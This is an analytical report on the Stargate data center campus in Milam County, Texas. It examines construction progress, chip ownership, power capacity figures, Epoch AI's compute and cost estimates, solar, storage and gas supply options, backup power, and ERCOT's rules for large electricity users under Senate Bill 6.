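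This division of work means a finished building can stand for months without doing any computing. Before handing over a hall, the developer normally has to connect it to a power supply and test the electrical and cooling systems under load. The tenant then brings in the servers, wires them into a network and tests them together. At Abilene, where OpenAI already uses Stargate buildings, the developer Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which take time to install even if nothing goes wrong.

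Power is a common cause of delay. SB Energy said in the prospectus that the utility Austin Energy was still completing the substation and transmission upgrades that Cosmos needs, according to Four Points News, although SB Energy already had all the important construction permits for the building. SB Energy also warned investors about long waits for power equipment, Latitude Media reported. Those waits could also delay the Milam County campus, even if its buildings are finished.

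The state registration does not define "completion", which can mean at least three things: the builders finish the structure, SB Energy hands over usable space, or OpenAI starts running computers. These can happen at different times in different halls, so OpenAI might be using part of the first building while contractors are still fitting out the rest.

### Who will own the chips

Epoch AI's page on the campus describes the chips as "owned by Softbank and used by OpenAI," but according to Baxtel's entry, OpenAI is supplying its own servers and accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computing in AI.

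The claim that SoftBank owns the chips is older. In an April 2026 review of the seven US Stargate sites, Epoch AI said it had inferred who owned the chips from 2025 announcements. At the time, SoftBank was the named partner for Milam County and Lordstown. Oracle was the named partner for most of the other sites, and Epoch AI expected it to own the hardware there. But in Milam County the partner turned out to be a landlord, and SB Energy describes its business as one in which the customer is responsible for the servers.

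The November filing is the best evidence available because it is the most recent source and comes from the landlord, which could be liable to investors for misdescribing what it has to pay for. It is also consistent with Baxtel. However, the available version is Quartr's automated summary, and the sentence describes SB Energy's general business model, not the Milam County leases in particular.

OpenAI could also provide the chips without owning them. According to a news item on Baxtel's site, OpenAI signed a six-year agreement in November 2026 for 457 MW of AI capacity from the cloud company TensorWave, which will deploy and operate AMD chips at several US sites that the item does not name. OpenAI could make a similar arrangement for Burlington with a cloud company, a leasing firm or SoftBank itself, in which case Epoch AI would be right about the owner. For now, it is safest to say that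 OpenAI is responsible for supplying the chips and that their legal owner is unknown.

Epoch AI lists the hardware at the campus as "unknown," although it expects Stargate sites in general to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later its Rubin generation. Kirkland & Ellis announced in August that in Ohio, Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment, but there are no reports of a similar arrangement in Milam County.

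### The construction record

Epoch AI's satellite images cover only the first six months of construction. They show land clearing in September 2025, the first foundations in early January 2026, and steel framing and roofing under way on the first building on March 23, 2026. SB Energy then had just under seven months left before the October date.

That pace was quick but not extraordinary. The Abilene building registered at $6.3 billion is scheduled to take nearly 14 months and is about a third larger than the one at Burlington.

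Epoch AI's March image shows steel only on the first building. Baxtel reports vertical construction on both buildings in April but does not cite a photograph or a document. If the report is right, the second building reached that stage within a few weeks, which is plausible if its foundations were already in.

Later sources give only brief updates. Epoch AI still listed no computing power at the site when it updated its page on July 8. SB Energy described the campus as under construction in the September prospectus, and its website still listed it that way in late November.

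### Whether SB Energy met the October date

SB Energy still had no operating data center on November 19, so OpenAI was not using the first building on October 15. It is unknown whether the structure was finished by then. The campus would still be "under construction" if one shell was complete and another building was not, or if a completed shell lacked working power and cooling.

The state register still listed the project's status as "Project Registered" after the October date had passed. That does not show the work was unfinished, because the status concerns the accessibility process and can easily lag behind construction. Epoch AI's April statement that regulatory filings indicated an October delivery is not independent support for the date, because its page on the campus cites the same state registration as its source for completion.

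SB Energy's revenue forecasts suggest that it never expected OpenAI to start paying rent in October. The company told investors at the end of August that it would "first achieve first phase revenue" at Cosmos, Four Points News reported. In the November filing, it forecast its first data center rent for late 2026. Since Cosmos was due to earn revenue before Milam County, OpenAI's first rent would probably come at the very end of 2026 or in 2027. Baxtel lists 2027 as the planned year for the campus.

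In January, OpenAI (2026) said that SB Energy's first data centers would enter service starting in 2026. Cosmos alone could still meet that date.

Given how much steel was standing in March, finishing the structure within a year of groundbreaking looks achievable. OpenAI did not have a usable data center there within that year, which would have been a much harder goal.

### How 1.2 GW fits with 753 MW

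OpenAI announced a 1.2 GW campus, and SB Energy now reports 753 MW. Reading the first figure as facility power and the second as IT capacity explains most, but not all, of the difference.

The Milam County campus would need about 1,054 MW of facility power for its 753 MW of IT capacity if it has the same ratio as Cosmos, another SB Energy site. Cosmos has 70 MW of utility capacity for 50 MW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio is 1.25 at the company's Ohio campus, which Kirkland & Ellis describes as a 10 GW data center with 8 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI estimated a ratio slightly above 1.4 for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, where it converted 1.4 GW of IT capacity into about 2 GW of facility power.

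| Basis for the ratio | Facility power per MW of IT capacity | Facility power for 753 MW of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy's Ohio campus | 1.25 MW | 941 MW |
| Cosmos, in Austin | 1.40 MW | 1,054 MW |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Epoch AI estimate) | 1.43 MW | 1,076 MW |
| Milam County, if 1.2 GW is facility power | 1.59 MW | 1,200 MW |

The Texas ratios are the better guides for Milam County. Epoch AI based its Shackelford County estimate on the state's hot summers and the extra electricity that closed-loop cooling needs. Both apply at Burlington. (Epoch AI wrote that it could not directly confirm closed-loop cooling there, but SB Energy has promised it.)

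A total of about 1,054 MW also fits SB Energy's description of the Milam project as a "1+ GW data center" in *Our Approach*, a page about its work with communities. That would be an odd way to describe 1.2 GW, and it would be wrong if the Ohio ratio applied, because that ratio gives less than 1 GW.

Epoch AI estimated 857 MW of IT capacity by treating the announced 1.2 GW as facility power and dividing it by 1.4. This was reasonable in July, when SB Energy had not yet published its own number. The prospectus now gives 753 MW, which is the better figure to use because it comes from the company building the campus.

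The estimated 1,054 MW is 146 MW less than the announced 1,200 MW. The 104 MW difference between Epoch AI's and SB Energy's IT figures is the same gap, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Unusually inefficient cooling is unlikely to explain the gap, because the campus would then need 59 percent more power than its computers use, compared with 40 percent at Cosmos. The 1.2 GW may instead be the most power the companies planned to secure for the site, including a reserve or room for expansion. OpenAI's January announcement called Milam County a "1.2 GW data center site," which is compatible with that reading.

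The 1.2 GW figure could also be left over from the larger design that Duke reported in June 2025, which had over a third more floor space than two buildings of the registered size. But OpenAI was already describing the smaller campus in October 2025, three months before it announced the lease, so it would have had to keep using the old figure after the plan shrank. SB Energy and OpenAI have not publicly explained the difference.

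SB Energy's website gives the Milam County campus a "total capacity" of about 750 MW, which is evidently its IT capacity, rounded. The same page gives the Ohio campus a total capacity of 10 GW, which is its facility power. These figures make the Ohio campus look about 13 times as large as the one in Milam County, when it is closer to 11 times as large by IT capacity.

The other figure comes from Cleanview, a directory of energy and data center projects, which lists the first building at 300 MW and expected to operate in 2027. Two buildings of that size would total 600 MW, well below every published figure for the campus, and Cleanview's entry gives no source for the 300 MW.

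### Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power

Epoch AI projects that the finished campus will have computing power equal to about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI will almost certainly install newer chips, each as powerful as several H100s.

Epoch AI makes the estimate by multiplying the power available to the computers, 857 MW, by the computing power it expects each megawatt to support, based on the trend in the efficiency of leading AI chips. The result depends heavily on the expected computing power per megawatt, because chips have been improving quickly.

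Epoch AI puts the Milam County and Abilene sites at 1.2 GW of facility power each, but it projects 2.5 million H100-equivalents in Milam County and 1 million at Abilene. It bases the Abilene figure on Crusoe's disclosure of the Blackwell chips in each building, while for Milam County it assumes future chips that do about two and a half times as much computing with the same power.

With the corrected figure of 753 MW instead of 857 MW, Epoch AI's method gives about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI filled the campus with the same chips as Abilene, the total would be closer to 0.9 million. The actual total is probably between the two if OpenAI starts installing chips in 2027 and finishes later, since the first halls would get older chips than the last.

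H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of newer chips. Epoch AI converts between chips using their highest advertised speed for 8-bit calculations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. Chips rarely sustain that speed, and memory and networking can matter just as much. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore train a model at quite different speeds.

### Its estimate of the cost

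Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $32.5 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT capacity. At that rate, 753 MW would cost $28.6 billion. Epoch AI's page on the campus does not split the total between buildings and chips.

Epoch AI's total looks low next to SB Energy's borrowing for Cosmos. If the Milam County buildings also cost $20 million per megawatt without servers, about $18 million per megawatt would be left for everything OpenAI has to install. Computing equipment is usually the most expensive part of an AI data center, so either the buildings will be much cheaper than Cosmos or the campus will cost more than Epoch AI expects. The buildings will probably be at least somewhat cheaper per megawatt, because Cosmos is a small project on a former office and laboratory campus.

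The estimate is still far more informative than the $470 million in the state registration or the $3 billion in the county's 2025 records. It is best read as a rough figure for the whole campus, including its computers. If OpenAI supplies the servers, SB Energy will not pay most of that amount.

### When the whole campus will be finished

Epoch AI expects the campus to be fully operational on December 31, 2028, a date it estimated from the pace of other large AI sites rather than from a construction schedule. It found that those sites had taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. Adding that to September 2025 gives roughly the start of 2028. Epoch AI then added a year because it thought delays were more likely than early finishes and its sample was still unproven.

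The extra year is a judgment, and it accounts for nearly a third of the projected construction time. The sample must also be small, because very few AI data centers had reached 1 GW by mid-2026. The Milam County campus may be easier to build than most of those, as it has only two buildings and, by SB Energy's figure, about 750 MW of computers. But SB Energy has less experience than the developers of the other sites, and when Epoch AI updated the page, its last image of the campus was more than three months old.

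OpenAI originally aimed to have 1.5 GW at Milam County and Lordstown combined by about March 2027. Epoch AI expects Lordstown to provide at most 0.3 GW of that, so nearly all of the 1.2 GW in Milam County would have to be ready 21 months before Epoch AI's date. No capacity was operating in late November 2026, so the goal now looks out of reach.

On its website, SB Energy makes an even broader promise of "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027," which is not a usable schedule for Milam County. The two projects it has under construction would draw only about 1.1 GW between them, and Latitude Media reported that the Ohio campus would not come online before 2028. SB Energy also lists sites of about 840 MW and 900 MW in Borden and Scurry counties in West Texas, but neither is in the portfolio of contracted projects it described to investors.

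The first halls at Burlington will probably open in 2027, judging by the state of the first building in March and the order in which SB Energy expects to receive rent. The second building started later and could follow within a year if power is available. The campus would then be ahead of Epoch AI's date, but a transformer shortage or a late power connection could easily cause enough delay to erase that lead.

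## How the campus is to be powered

According to OpenAI, SB Energy plans to build new power plants and storage to supply most of the campus's electricity. In their announcements, the companies do not identify the plants or say that they will be solar. SB Energy's history suggests solar, but matching the campus's yearly consumption would take about six times the output of the neighboring Orion solar farms.

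### What the companies have promised

The January 2026 lease announcement had one sentence about power. OpenAI wrote that it and SB Energy planned to build "new generation" for the campus and "protect Texas ratepayers," or electricity customers. The announcement did not specify the type of plant, the amount of power or a date.

OpenAI made the fullest version of the promise in *Stargate Community*, its commitments to the places that host its data centers. It wrote that SB Energy "plans to fund and build new energy generation and storage" for "the majority" of the campus's power. This version adds storage, makes SB Energy responsible for the cost and implies that some of the power will come from elsewhere. OpenAI did not explain whether "majority" means most of the electricity used over a year or most of the power needed at any moment. A large solar farm could generate more than half of the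 campus's yearly electricity but would supply none at night.

On the same page, OpenAI named the utilities for Wisconsin and Michigan and described how the arrangements would avoid passing costs on to other customers, but it did neither for Milam County.

The claim that new solar generation and batteries will power the campus comes from a trade press article, pv magazine USA's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026), which did not attribute it to anyone. The article also described the $1 billion as money for renewable energy, whereas the companies had said it would support SB Energy's growth in data centers and their energy infrastructure. The solar detail could therefore be an inference from SB Energy's past work.

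Both companies wrote to Governor Greg Abbott in August to support his call for more accountability from data centers and other large electricity users. Hossfeld (2026), SB Energy's co-chief executive, told Abbott the company planned to invest about $150 billion in Texas over five years, including in "gigawatts of new energy generation." He did not link any of it to Burlington. He also backed more disclosure of projected electricity demand but did not give a figure for the campus's demand.

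In its own letter, OpenAI (2026) said it would "work to support new power generation in Texas," which is weaker than a promise to build it. It also pledged that households and small businesses would not pay for infrastructure that "OpenAI-developed projects" require. SB Energy is developing the Burlington campus, so that pledge may not cover it.

### The evidence for particular plants

In its April review of the Stargate sites, Epoch AI listed the campus's power source as "On-site (unknown type)." Baxtel names Oncor, which runs power lines across much of north and central Texas, as the campus's utility. Both can be right if the campus has its own plants and a grid connection. That would also fit OpenAI's promise that the new plants will supply most of the power.

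SB Energy does not appear to have had any new power plant running in the county by spring 2026. GridInfo's *Summary of Electricity Activity in Milam County, TX*, which covers the period up to March 2026, lists 14 power plants. Solar farms produced all of the county's electricity, about 1.9 million megawatt-hours a year. The only plants listed under SB Energy's local companies were the three Orion solar farms.

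There is little sign of battery storage either. When Orion opened in 2024, Industrial Info's *SB Energy's 900-MW Orion Solar Belt Online in Milam County, Texas* said it would probably get batteries later. In August 2026, GridInfo's *Orion I Solar Project* still listed none at that farm. SiliconANGLE reported from the prospectus that SB Energy is building two storage facilities in California, one with a 580 MW solar array. Those are on a different grid and cannot supply a data center in Central Texas.

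Gas remains a possibility. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) pointed out that SB Energy told investors it was investing in the early development of large gas-fired plants "to supply our data centers," but did not name the data centers. The statement most obviously fits the Ohio campus, where almost all of the planned power is gas. It could also refer to other sites, because SB Energy expects another SoftBank affiliate to develop the Ohio gas plants and does not expect to own or operate them.

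Another developer, SL Energy Power Plant I, LLC, has proposed a gas plant in Milam County that would be large enough for the campus. The plant would have a capacity of 1,264 MW and start operating in April 2028, according to *Sandow Lakes Energy Station (ERCOT-27INR0071)* by InfraSure, a power plant data service. The developer applied for a grid connection in March 2024, more than a year before SB Energy's data center plan became public, and had not yet signed a connection agreement. InfraSure does not link the plant to the campus, and the similar size may be a coincidence.

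Three sets of public records could establish how the campus will be powered. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, keeps a list of plants that have applied to connect. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), which oversees ERCOT, publishes filings in its cases. State air permits would be the most revealing for gas or diesel because turbines and engines, unlike solar panels, need permission to emit pollution.

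### How much solar and storage it would take

If the finished campus draws about 1,054 MW around the clock, it will use 9.2 TWh a year (1,054 MW multiplied by 8,760 hours). That is about an eighth of the 78 TWh that the U.S. Energy Information Administration expects all the large solar farms on ERCOT's grid to generate in 2026.

How much solar this would take depends on the capacity factor, a plant's average output over a year as a share of its nameplate capacity. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp et al., 2025) reports average capacity factors from 17 percent in the least sunny parts of the United States to 31 percent in the sunniest. InfraSure's *Orion I Solar Project* gives Orion I a capacity factor of 25.4 percent, and InfraSure gives 25.2 percent for both Orion II and Orion III.

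These percentages do not apply to the 900 MW usually given for Orion. SB Energy states that figure in "MWdc," the combined rating of the panels, which produce direct current. Inverters convert this to alternating current for the grid, and developers normally install more panels than the inverters can handle at full sun. Orion I has 260 MW of panels but can deliver only 200 MW. Orion II and III can deliver 250 MW each, so Orion's total nameplate capacity on the grid side is 700 MW.

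Multiplying 900 MW by a capacity factor of 27 percent gives 2.1 TWh a year, but the three farms generate about 1.55 TWh, roughly a quarter less. To match its consumption over a year, the campus would need 3.9 GW of solar at a capacity factor of 27 percent, or 4.2 GW at Orion's measured average of 25.3 percent. Reaching 4.2 GW would take about 5.4 GW of panels.

The table shows how these requirements change with the load. The storage column lists the energy that batteries would have to deliver during a 14-hour winter night.

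| Average facility power | Electricity used per year | Solar needed to match it | Multiple of Orion's output | Storage for one night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 527 MW (one building at full power) | 4.6 TWh | 2.1 GW | 3.0 | 7.4 GWh |
| 750 MW (both buildings at about 70 percent) | 6.6 TWh | 3.0 GW | 4.2 | 10.5 GWh |
| 1,054 MW (both buildings at full power) | 9.2 TWh | 4.2 GW | 6.0 | 14.8 GWh |
| 1,200 MW (the announced capacity) | 10.5 TWh | 4.7 GW | 6.8 | 16.8 GWh |

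The first row is also the minimum needed to meet OpenAI's promise if "majority" means just over half of the full campus's yearly electricity and all the new plants are solar. SB Energy would then have to build about 2.1 GW of solar, three times its capacity at Orion.

Even these figures are a little low, because batteries return less electricity than they take in. If they lose a typical 15 percent and power the campus for an average of 12 hours a night, the solar requirement at full power rises from 4.2 GW to about 4.5 GW.

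SB Energy could plausibly find that much solar. In January it had more than 15 GW of solar and 12 GWh of storage in development, pv magazine USA reported. But developers never finish many of the projects in their pipelines. Seel and colleagues estimate that, if past patterns hold, only about 9 percent of the solar capacity now waiting to connect to US grids will be built. The storage needed for one night would also exceed all the storage SB Energy had in development nationwide.

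Seel and colleagues put the average cost of new US solar farms in 2024 at $1.61 per watt and of the batteries paired with them at $458 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, 4.2 GW of solar would cost about $6.7 billion and 14.8 GWh of batteries about $6.8 billion. The total of $13.5 billion would be more than 40 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the whole campus, including the computers. SB Energy would probably pay less than this, because large projects cost less per unit to build.

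### Why Orion is not spare supply

Baxtel writes that both data center buildings draw their power from Orion. This may turn out to be partly true physically, because electricity flows to nearby users. On a sunny day, a campus on the same network would probably use some of Orion's output regardless of the contracts.

But Google already has a contract for that power. SB Energy does not give Google's share, but it calls Google's data center the farms' "anchor customer," a term that allows for smaller buyers.

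If OpenAI also counted Orion as its supply, two companies would be claiming the same electricity. If SB Energy managed to move the contract from Google to OpenAI, Google would have to get replacement power from other plants. Texas would have another very large data center and no additional electricity to run it, which the promise of new generation is meant to prevent.

Orion is also too small to power the full campus. Its entire output would cover about 17 percent of the campus's yearly use, and even at noon in midsummer its 700 MW would fall about 350 MW short of demand.

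SB Energy may be able to reuse Orion's grid connection. It feeds into the 345-kilovolt network, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and is unused at night. Batteries beside the solar farms could send power through it then, if Google's contract allows it and ERCOT approves. They would make Orion's power available at more useful times but would not increase the total.

### Three ways to supply the campus

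SB Energy could keep its promise by supplying the campus over a private wire, by adding plants to the public grid, or by doing both. OpenAI could also buy enough renewable electricity on paper to match what the campus uses. Companies often describe all of these arrangements as powering a data center with clean energy, but their effects are quite different.

A private wire is a direct line from a power plant to a customer that does not pass through the public grid. pv magazine USA reported that developers like private wires because they can avoid waiting years for grid upgrades, but it was describing the industry, not SB Energy's plan for Burlington. The advantage shrinks if the customer also wants backup power from the grid, since it then needs a grid connection too.

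In Texas the usual legal form is a private use network. Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT* defines this as a network that connects to ERCOT's system at a single point and serves only its owner's load, without sales to anyone else. This could be a problem at Burlington, where SB Energy would own the plants and OpenAI would use the electricity. The companies might have to arrange ownership or billing to fit the definition.

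With a private wire, the campus depends heavily on a few local plants, so a hailstorm or a broken transformer could cut much of its supply unless it has a backup. Its emissions are easy to trace, being close to zero when solar panels or batteries supply it and substantial if the on-site plant burns gas, as at three other Stargate sites in Epoch AI's review. Other customers benefit because the campus buys little power in the wholesale market and does not push up the price. However, if ERCOT has to keep plants and lines ready for the campus's occasional use, those customers can end up covering whatever part of its share of the cost the campus does not pay.

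SB Energy could instead connect new plants to the grid and have the campus draw power through Oncor. Google's arrangement with Orion already works this way. The campus could then draw on every plant in ERCOT, which would be more reliable than depending on a few local plants, but any statewide shortage would also affect it.

The emissions are harder to work out in that case. New solar farms would reduce gas use during the day, but at night the campus would still draw about a gigawatt, and other plants would have to generate more to supply it. Gas provided an average of 44 percent of ERCOT's electricity from 2021 to 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. If the campus's supply had the same mix, it would use about 4 TWh of gas-fired electricity a year. For other customers, new solar would hold prices down around midday, while the campus would push them up after sunset.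 They could also have to pay for new transmission lines, depending on how the PUC divides the costs.

Annual matching is the loosest arrangement. A company adds up its consumption over a year and buys the same amount of renewable electricity, or certificates that represent it, from plants that may be far away and generate at other times. The campus would run on grid power and be as reliable as the grid. If OpenAI's purchases paid for plants that nobody would otherwise have built, they would affect emissions and prices much as if SB Energy had connected new plants to the grid. If OpenAI bought certificates from existing solar farms, the campus would add demand in Texas without adding supply, and OpenAI could still report that it ran on 100 percent renewable energy.

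OpenAI has promised new generation, which rules out relying on existing plants. The promise doesn't specify whether the power will reach the campus over a private wire or through the grid. Epoch AI's "on-site" label suggests a private wire, but Epoch AI may have taken the label from OpenAI's wording, and "generation and storage to supply the majority of the power" could describe plants on the other side of the county. A private wire with Oncor as a backup seems slightly more likely than delivery through the grid.

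### SB Energy's case for building both

SB Energy's prospectus, as quoted by Renaissance Capital, describes the company's model as "vertically integrated" and "power-first." This means that one company is responsible for both the electricity and the data center, and finds the electricity before designing the data center. SB Energy claims on its website that it can improve reliability and get power to customers sooner by managing data centers, power plants and the grid together.

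The argument about speed has some merit. According to pv magazine USA, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie considers access to power the main obstacle to the growth of AI. It counted more than 24 GW of new demand from US data center announcements in the first half of 2025, over three times as much as a year earlier. Solar farms and batteries also suit a campus that opens in stages, because a developer can add them in blocks as each data hall opens. A large gas or nuclear plant delivers most of its power at once, often years later.

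Google's parent company, Alphabet, reached a similar conclusion and agreed in December 2025 to buy the energy developer Intersect Power for $4.75 billion so that it could build data centers and power plants side by side.

SB Energy brought Orion, also in Milam County, into full operation within two years of Google's contract. If it had started new solar farms when OpenAI signed the lease for the Burlington campus in January 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would finish them around the end of 2027. The first data halls will probably open earlier that year, so they may well start on grid power or temporary generators even if the long-term plan succeeds.

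The company's plans in Ohio also weaken its argument, because SB Energy will not control the power supply at its largest project, even though its model is supposed to put power first. It will leave the gas plants there to others, and it told investors that the plants' developer and owner are responsible for the permits.

### Cloudy weeks

The main technical objection to running the campus on solar power is the weather. Batteries that can power a data center overnight do little good if the next day is too cloudy to recharge them.

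Solar output falls in winter even without unusual weather. Orion III generated 91.2 GWh in three months of last winter, about 16 percent of its annual output, according to GridInfo's *Orion III Solar Project*. Orion I generated a third of its annual output in three months of the following summer. Solar farms that matched the campus's consumption over a year would therefore supply only about two-thirds of what it used in winter. To cover an average winter, the campus would need around 6.3 GW of solar instead of 4.2 GW.

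If a week of cloud cut the output of 4.2 GW of solar farms to a third of its average, the campus would be short by about 118 GWh, eight times the storage it needs for one night. At the 2024 price, batteries to fill that gap would cost about $54 billion, well above Epoch AI's $32.5 billion estimate for the entire campus. SB Energy could instead build three times as many solar farms for roughly $20 billion, but much of their output would be wasted in summer.

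Other developers have avoided the problem by adding gas. Patel (2026) reports in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* that Google's Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle will combine more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas. Google included gas even though it had its own renewable energy developer and a windier site than Burlington. SB Energy itself proposed new gas plants "to balance data center power demand" in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for federal help with permits in Ohio.

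OpenAI and SB Energy have promised that solar and batteries will supply a majority of the campus's power, not all of it, and a grid connection can supply the rest. OpenAI writes in *Stargate Community* that it is developing ways to cut its data centers' consumption when the grid is under stress. Data centers can delay some AI work, such as training a new model, but they generally have to answer users' questions right away.

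This reply answers the objection as it applies to the companies' promise, but it shifts the problem to the grid. A cloudy winter week reduces solar output across much of Texas at once, and cold weather raises demand for heating. The campus would draw as much as a gigawatt from the ERCOT grid just when other customers needed more power, so someone has to pay for plants that can run in those weeks. Most of them would probably burn gas, whether at Burlington or elsewhere in the state.

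Cutting consumption would help for a few hours, but doing so for a week would be expensive. OpenAI would owe rent even if the computers were off, and by the earlier estimates the rent alone would be about $5 million to $7 million a day.

### Backup power at the campus

A data center normally has two layers of protection against a power failure. Batteries inside the building take over instantly and last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, but they can't replace a main supply because diesel is expensive and air permits usually limit how many hours they can run.

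The announcements from OpenAI and SB Energy do not mention backup generators for the campus. Large diesel units usually produce 2 or 3 MW each, so covering all 1,054 MW would take 350 to 530 of them. OpenAI may have chosen less backup capacity, because a company training an AI model can save its progress regularly and resume after an interruption. It can therefore leave some computers without generators and protect only the network, the cooling and the machines that serve users.

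Backup power also affects whether the campus can keep running in a grid emergency. Under a 2025 state law, ERCOT can order large users to switch to their backup generators or reduce their consumption, according to the law firm Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers*. The state set a similar condition in July 2026 when it allowed an AI data center to connect beside a wind farm, requiring it to cut its grid use rapidly in an emergency, according to Wilden's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026). Generators would let the campus keep computing through such an order instead of shutting down computers, but they would add local pollution and noise.

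The large batteries in SB Energy's power plan could also provide some of the backup power. Fully charged, they would hold 14.8 GWh, enough to run the whole campus for 14 hours without diesel. But batteries that discharge every night to replace solar power are nearly empty by morning, so SB Energy would have to keep some charge in reserve or build more storage than it needs each day.

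## The Texas grid and its rules for large users, 2025 to 2026

SB Energy needs ERCOT's approval to switch the data center on unless it runs the campus entirely on its own power plants. Texas has changed the rules for that approval several times since SB Energy's plan became public in June 2025, and in August 2026 the governor halted all new approvals. Construction at Burlington continued, but the rules could limit how much power the campus gets in 2027.

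### A grid largely separate from the rest of the country

ERCOT's links to neighboring grids can carry only about 1.2 GW, roughly what the campus alone may draw, so in a shortage Texas has to depend almost entirely on its own power plants. This separation also exempts the grid from most federal regulation of electricity markets. The Texas legislature and the PUC write the rules, and they can change them faster than regulators elsewhere, as Compute Law Blog points out.

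In most of ERCOT's territory, separate companies generate, sell and deliver electricity. If the campus uses the grid, Oncor would charge a regulated rate to deliver the electricity, and OpenAI or SB Energy would buy it from a retailer or a power plant.

ERCOT's market mainly pays power plants for the energy they deliver. Several other US grids also pay plants to be available in future years. Texas relies on high prices during shortages to attract investment in new plants, so nobody has to build one when a developer asks to connect a data center.

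New power plants can connect quickly in Texas because ERCOT looks mainly at the lines a plant needs nearby and tells the plant to cut its output if lines farther away become overloaded. In much of the country, developers have to wait for studies of the wider network and often pay to upgrade it. In July 2025, the lawyers Tsveklova and Jamison (2025), in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*, still listed streamlined connection among the reasons large users found Texas attractive.

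### Why most of the requests may never be built

The record for demand on ERCOT's grid is 85,508 MW, set on August 10, 2023, according to a June explainer by ERCOT (2026). By early August 2026, large users were asking to connect about 474 GW, more than five times that record. Data centers made up roughly 90 percent of the total (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

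Most of this demand is recent. The queue grew from 56 GW to 205 GW in the year to October 2025, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). ERCOT received 519 requests from large users in two years, compared with 24 in the year before that, according to *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026).

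Requesting power costs little compared with building a data center, so a developer can apply at several sites and build only at the one that gets power first. A developer can also apply before finding a tenant, as speculators have done across the state. SB Energy's project had no tenant in June 2025.

Money is another limit. If the data centers in the queue cost as much per gigawatt as the 1.2 GW Milam County campus, which Epoch AI estimates at $32.5 billion, they would cost about $11.6 trillion, more than a third of annual US economic output. "The projections are insane," Dominic Boyer, who studies energy politics at Rice University, told Foxhall and colleagues.

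State officials think 65 GW is the amount most likely to be built by 2032, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026). That is only a seventh of the queue, but it equals three-quarters of the record peak.

### Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, the state's main law on large electricity users, took effect on June 20, 2025 (Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025)). The law left many details to the PUC, which was still writing rules in November 2025. The table lists the main provisions from the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

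| Provision | What it requires | Does it apply to the campus? |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | The standards cover new or expanded connections at sites that would use more than 75 MW | Yes |
| Study fee | The customer pays at least $100,000 for the first study of its connection | Probably |
| Disclosures | The customer reports similar requests elsewhere in Texas and any backup generators | Probably |
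| Land and money | The customer proves its right to the site and makes a financial commitment toward new power lines | Probably |
| Emergency cuts | Utilities must be able to cut power to high-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Review of deals with existing plants | ERCOT and the PUC review direct connections between new large users and plants already in operation | Only if it connects directly to Orion |

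The campus is far above the threshold. Each of the first building's four halls would have about 94 MW of IT capacity, so even one hall would exceed it. Cosmos, SB Energy's Austin data center, has 70 MW of utility capacity in its first phase and appears to fall just below it. This may be one reason SB Energy expects to earn rent there first.

ERCOT also calculates that 75 MW can power 18,750 homes at peak hours. At that rate, 1.2 GW would power 300,000 homes, not the 900,000 implied by the figure that circulated when OpenAI signed the lease. Texas homes use much more electricity on a hot afternoon than on average.

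The "probably" entries depend on when SB Energy applied to connect, which it has not disclosed. Applying early would not necessarily avoid the newer requirements, because ERCOT later required some unfinished projects to make disclosures, prove their land rights and provide financial security to keep their place.

The disclosures matter more than the $100,000 fee, which is less than half an hour of the campus's estimated rent. If SB Energy has reported its backup generators, ERCOT knows how many there are, but the law keeps sensitive customer information confidential.

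#### Cuts in an emergency

SB Energy had no finished building at Burlington when 2025 ended, so the campus almost certainly falls after the cutoff date and is subject to the rule on emergency power cuts.

The law gives ERCOT two ways to reduce a large user's demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy in the market, it can have the utility order customers with backup generators to run them or use less power. If that is not enough and ERCOT has to start rolling blackouts, the utility must be able to cut power to the campus too. Before the law, large users could more easily keep their power while homes lost theirs.

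Senate Bill 6 also calls for a service in which large users compete to be paid for cutting their electricity demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. OpenAI could be a candidate, since it says it is developing ways to reduce its data centers' consumption. But the law excludes customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise, so OpenAI would have to choose between joining the service and cutting back in response to prices.

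#### Deals with existing power plants

When a data center connects directly to an existing plant, other customers can lose power they were relying on. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires a review of the connection if the plant was registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the connection once it has the necessary information, and the PUC then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the PUC misses its deadline, the connection is approved automatically.

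New solar farms built for the campus would not need this review. Orion probably would, because it was already operating in 2024 to supply Google. An exemption applies if the data center customer's parent company owned most of the plant on January 1, 2025. OpenAI could not use this exemption because it did not own Orion. SB Energy might qualify if it counted as the customer, because SoftBank is the parent of both the solar farms and the company building the data center. The PUC must post its decisions online, so a reviewed deal with Orion would eventually become public.

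### Batch Zero

ERCOT used to study each large user's connection separately. This stopped working once dozens of requests began arriving, because each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. ERCOT now studies requests in groups. The PUC approved the rules for the first group, called Batch Zero, on June 18, 2026.

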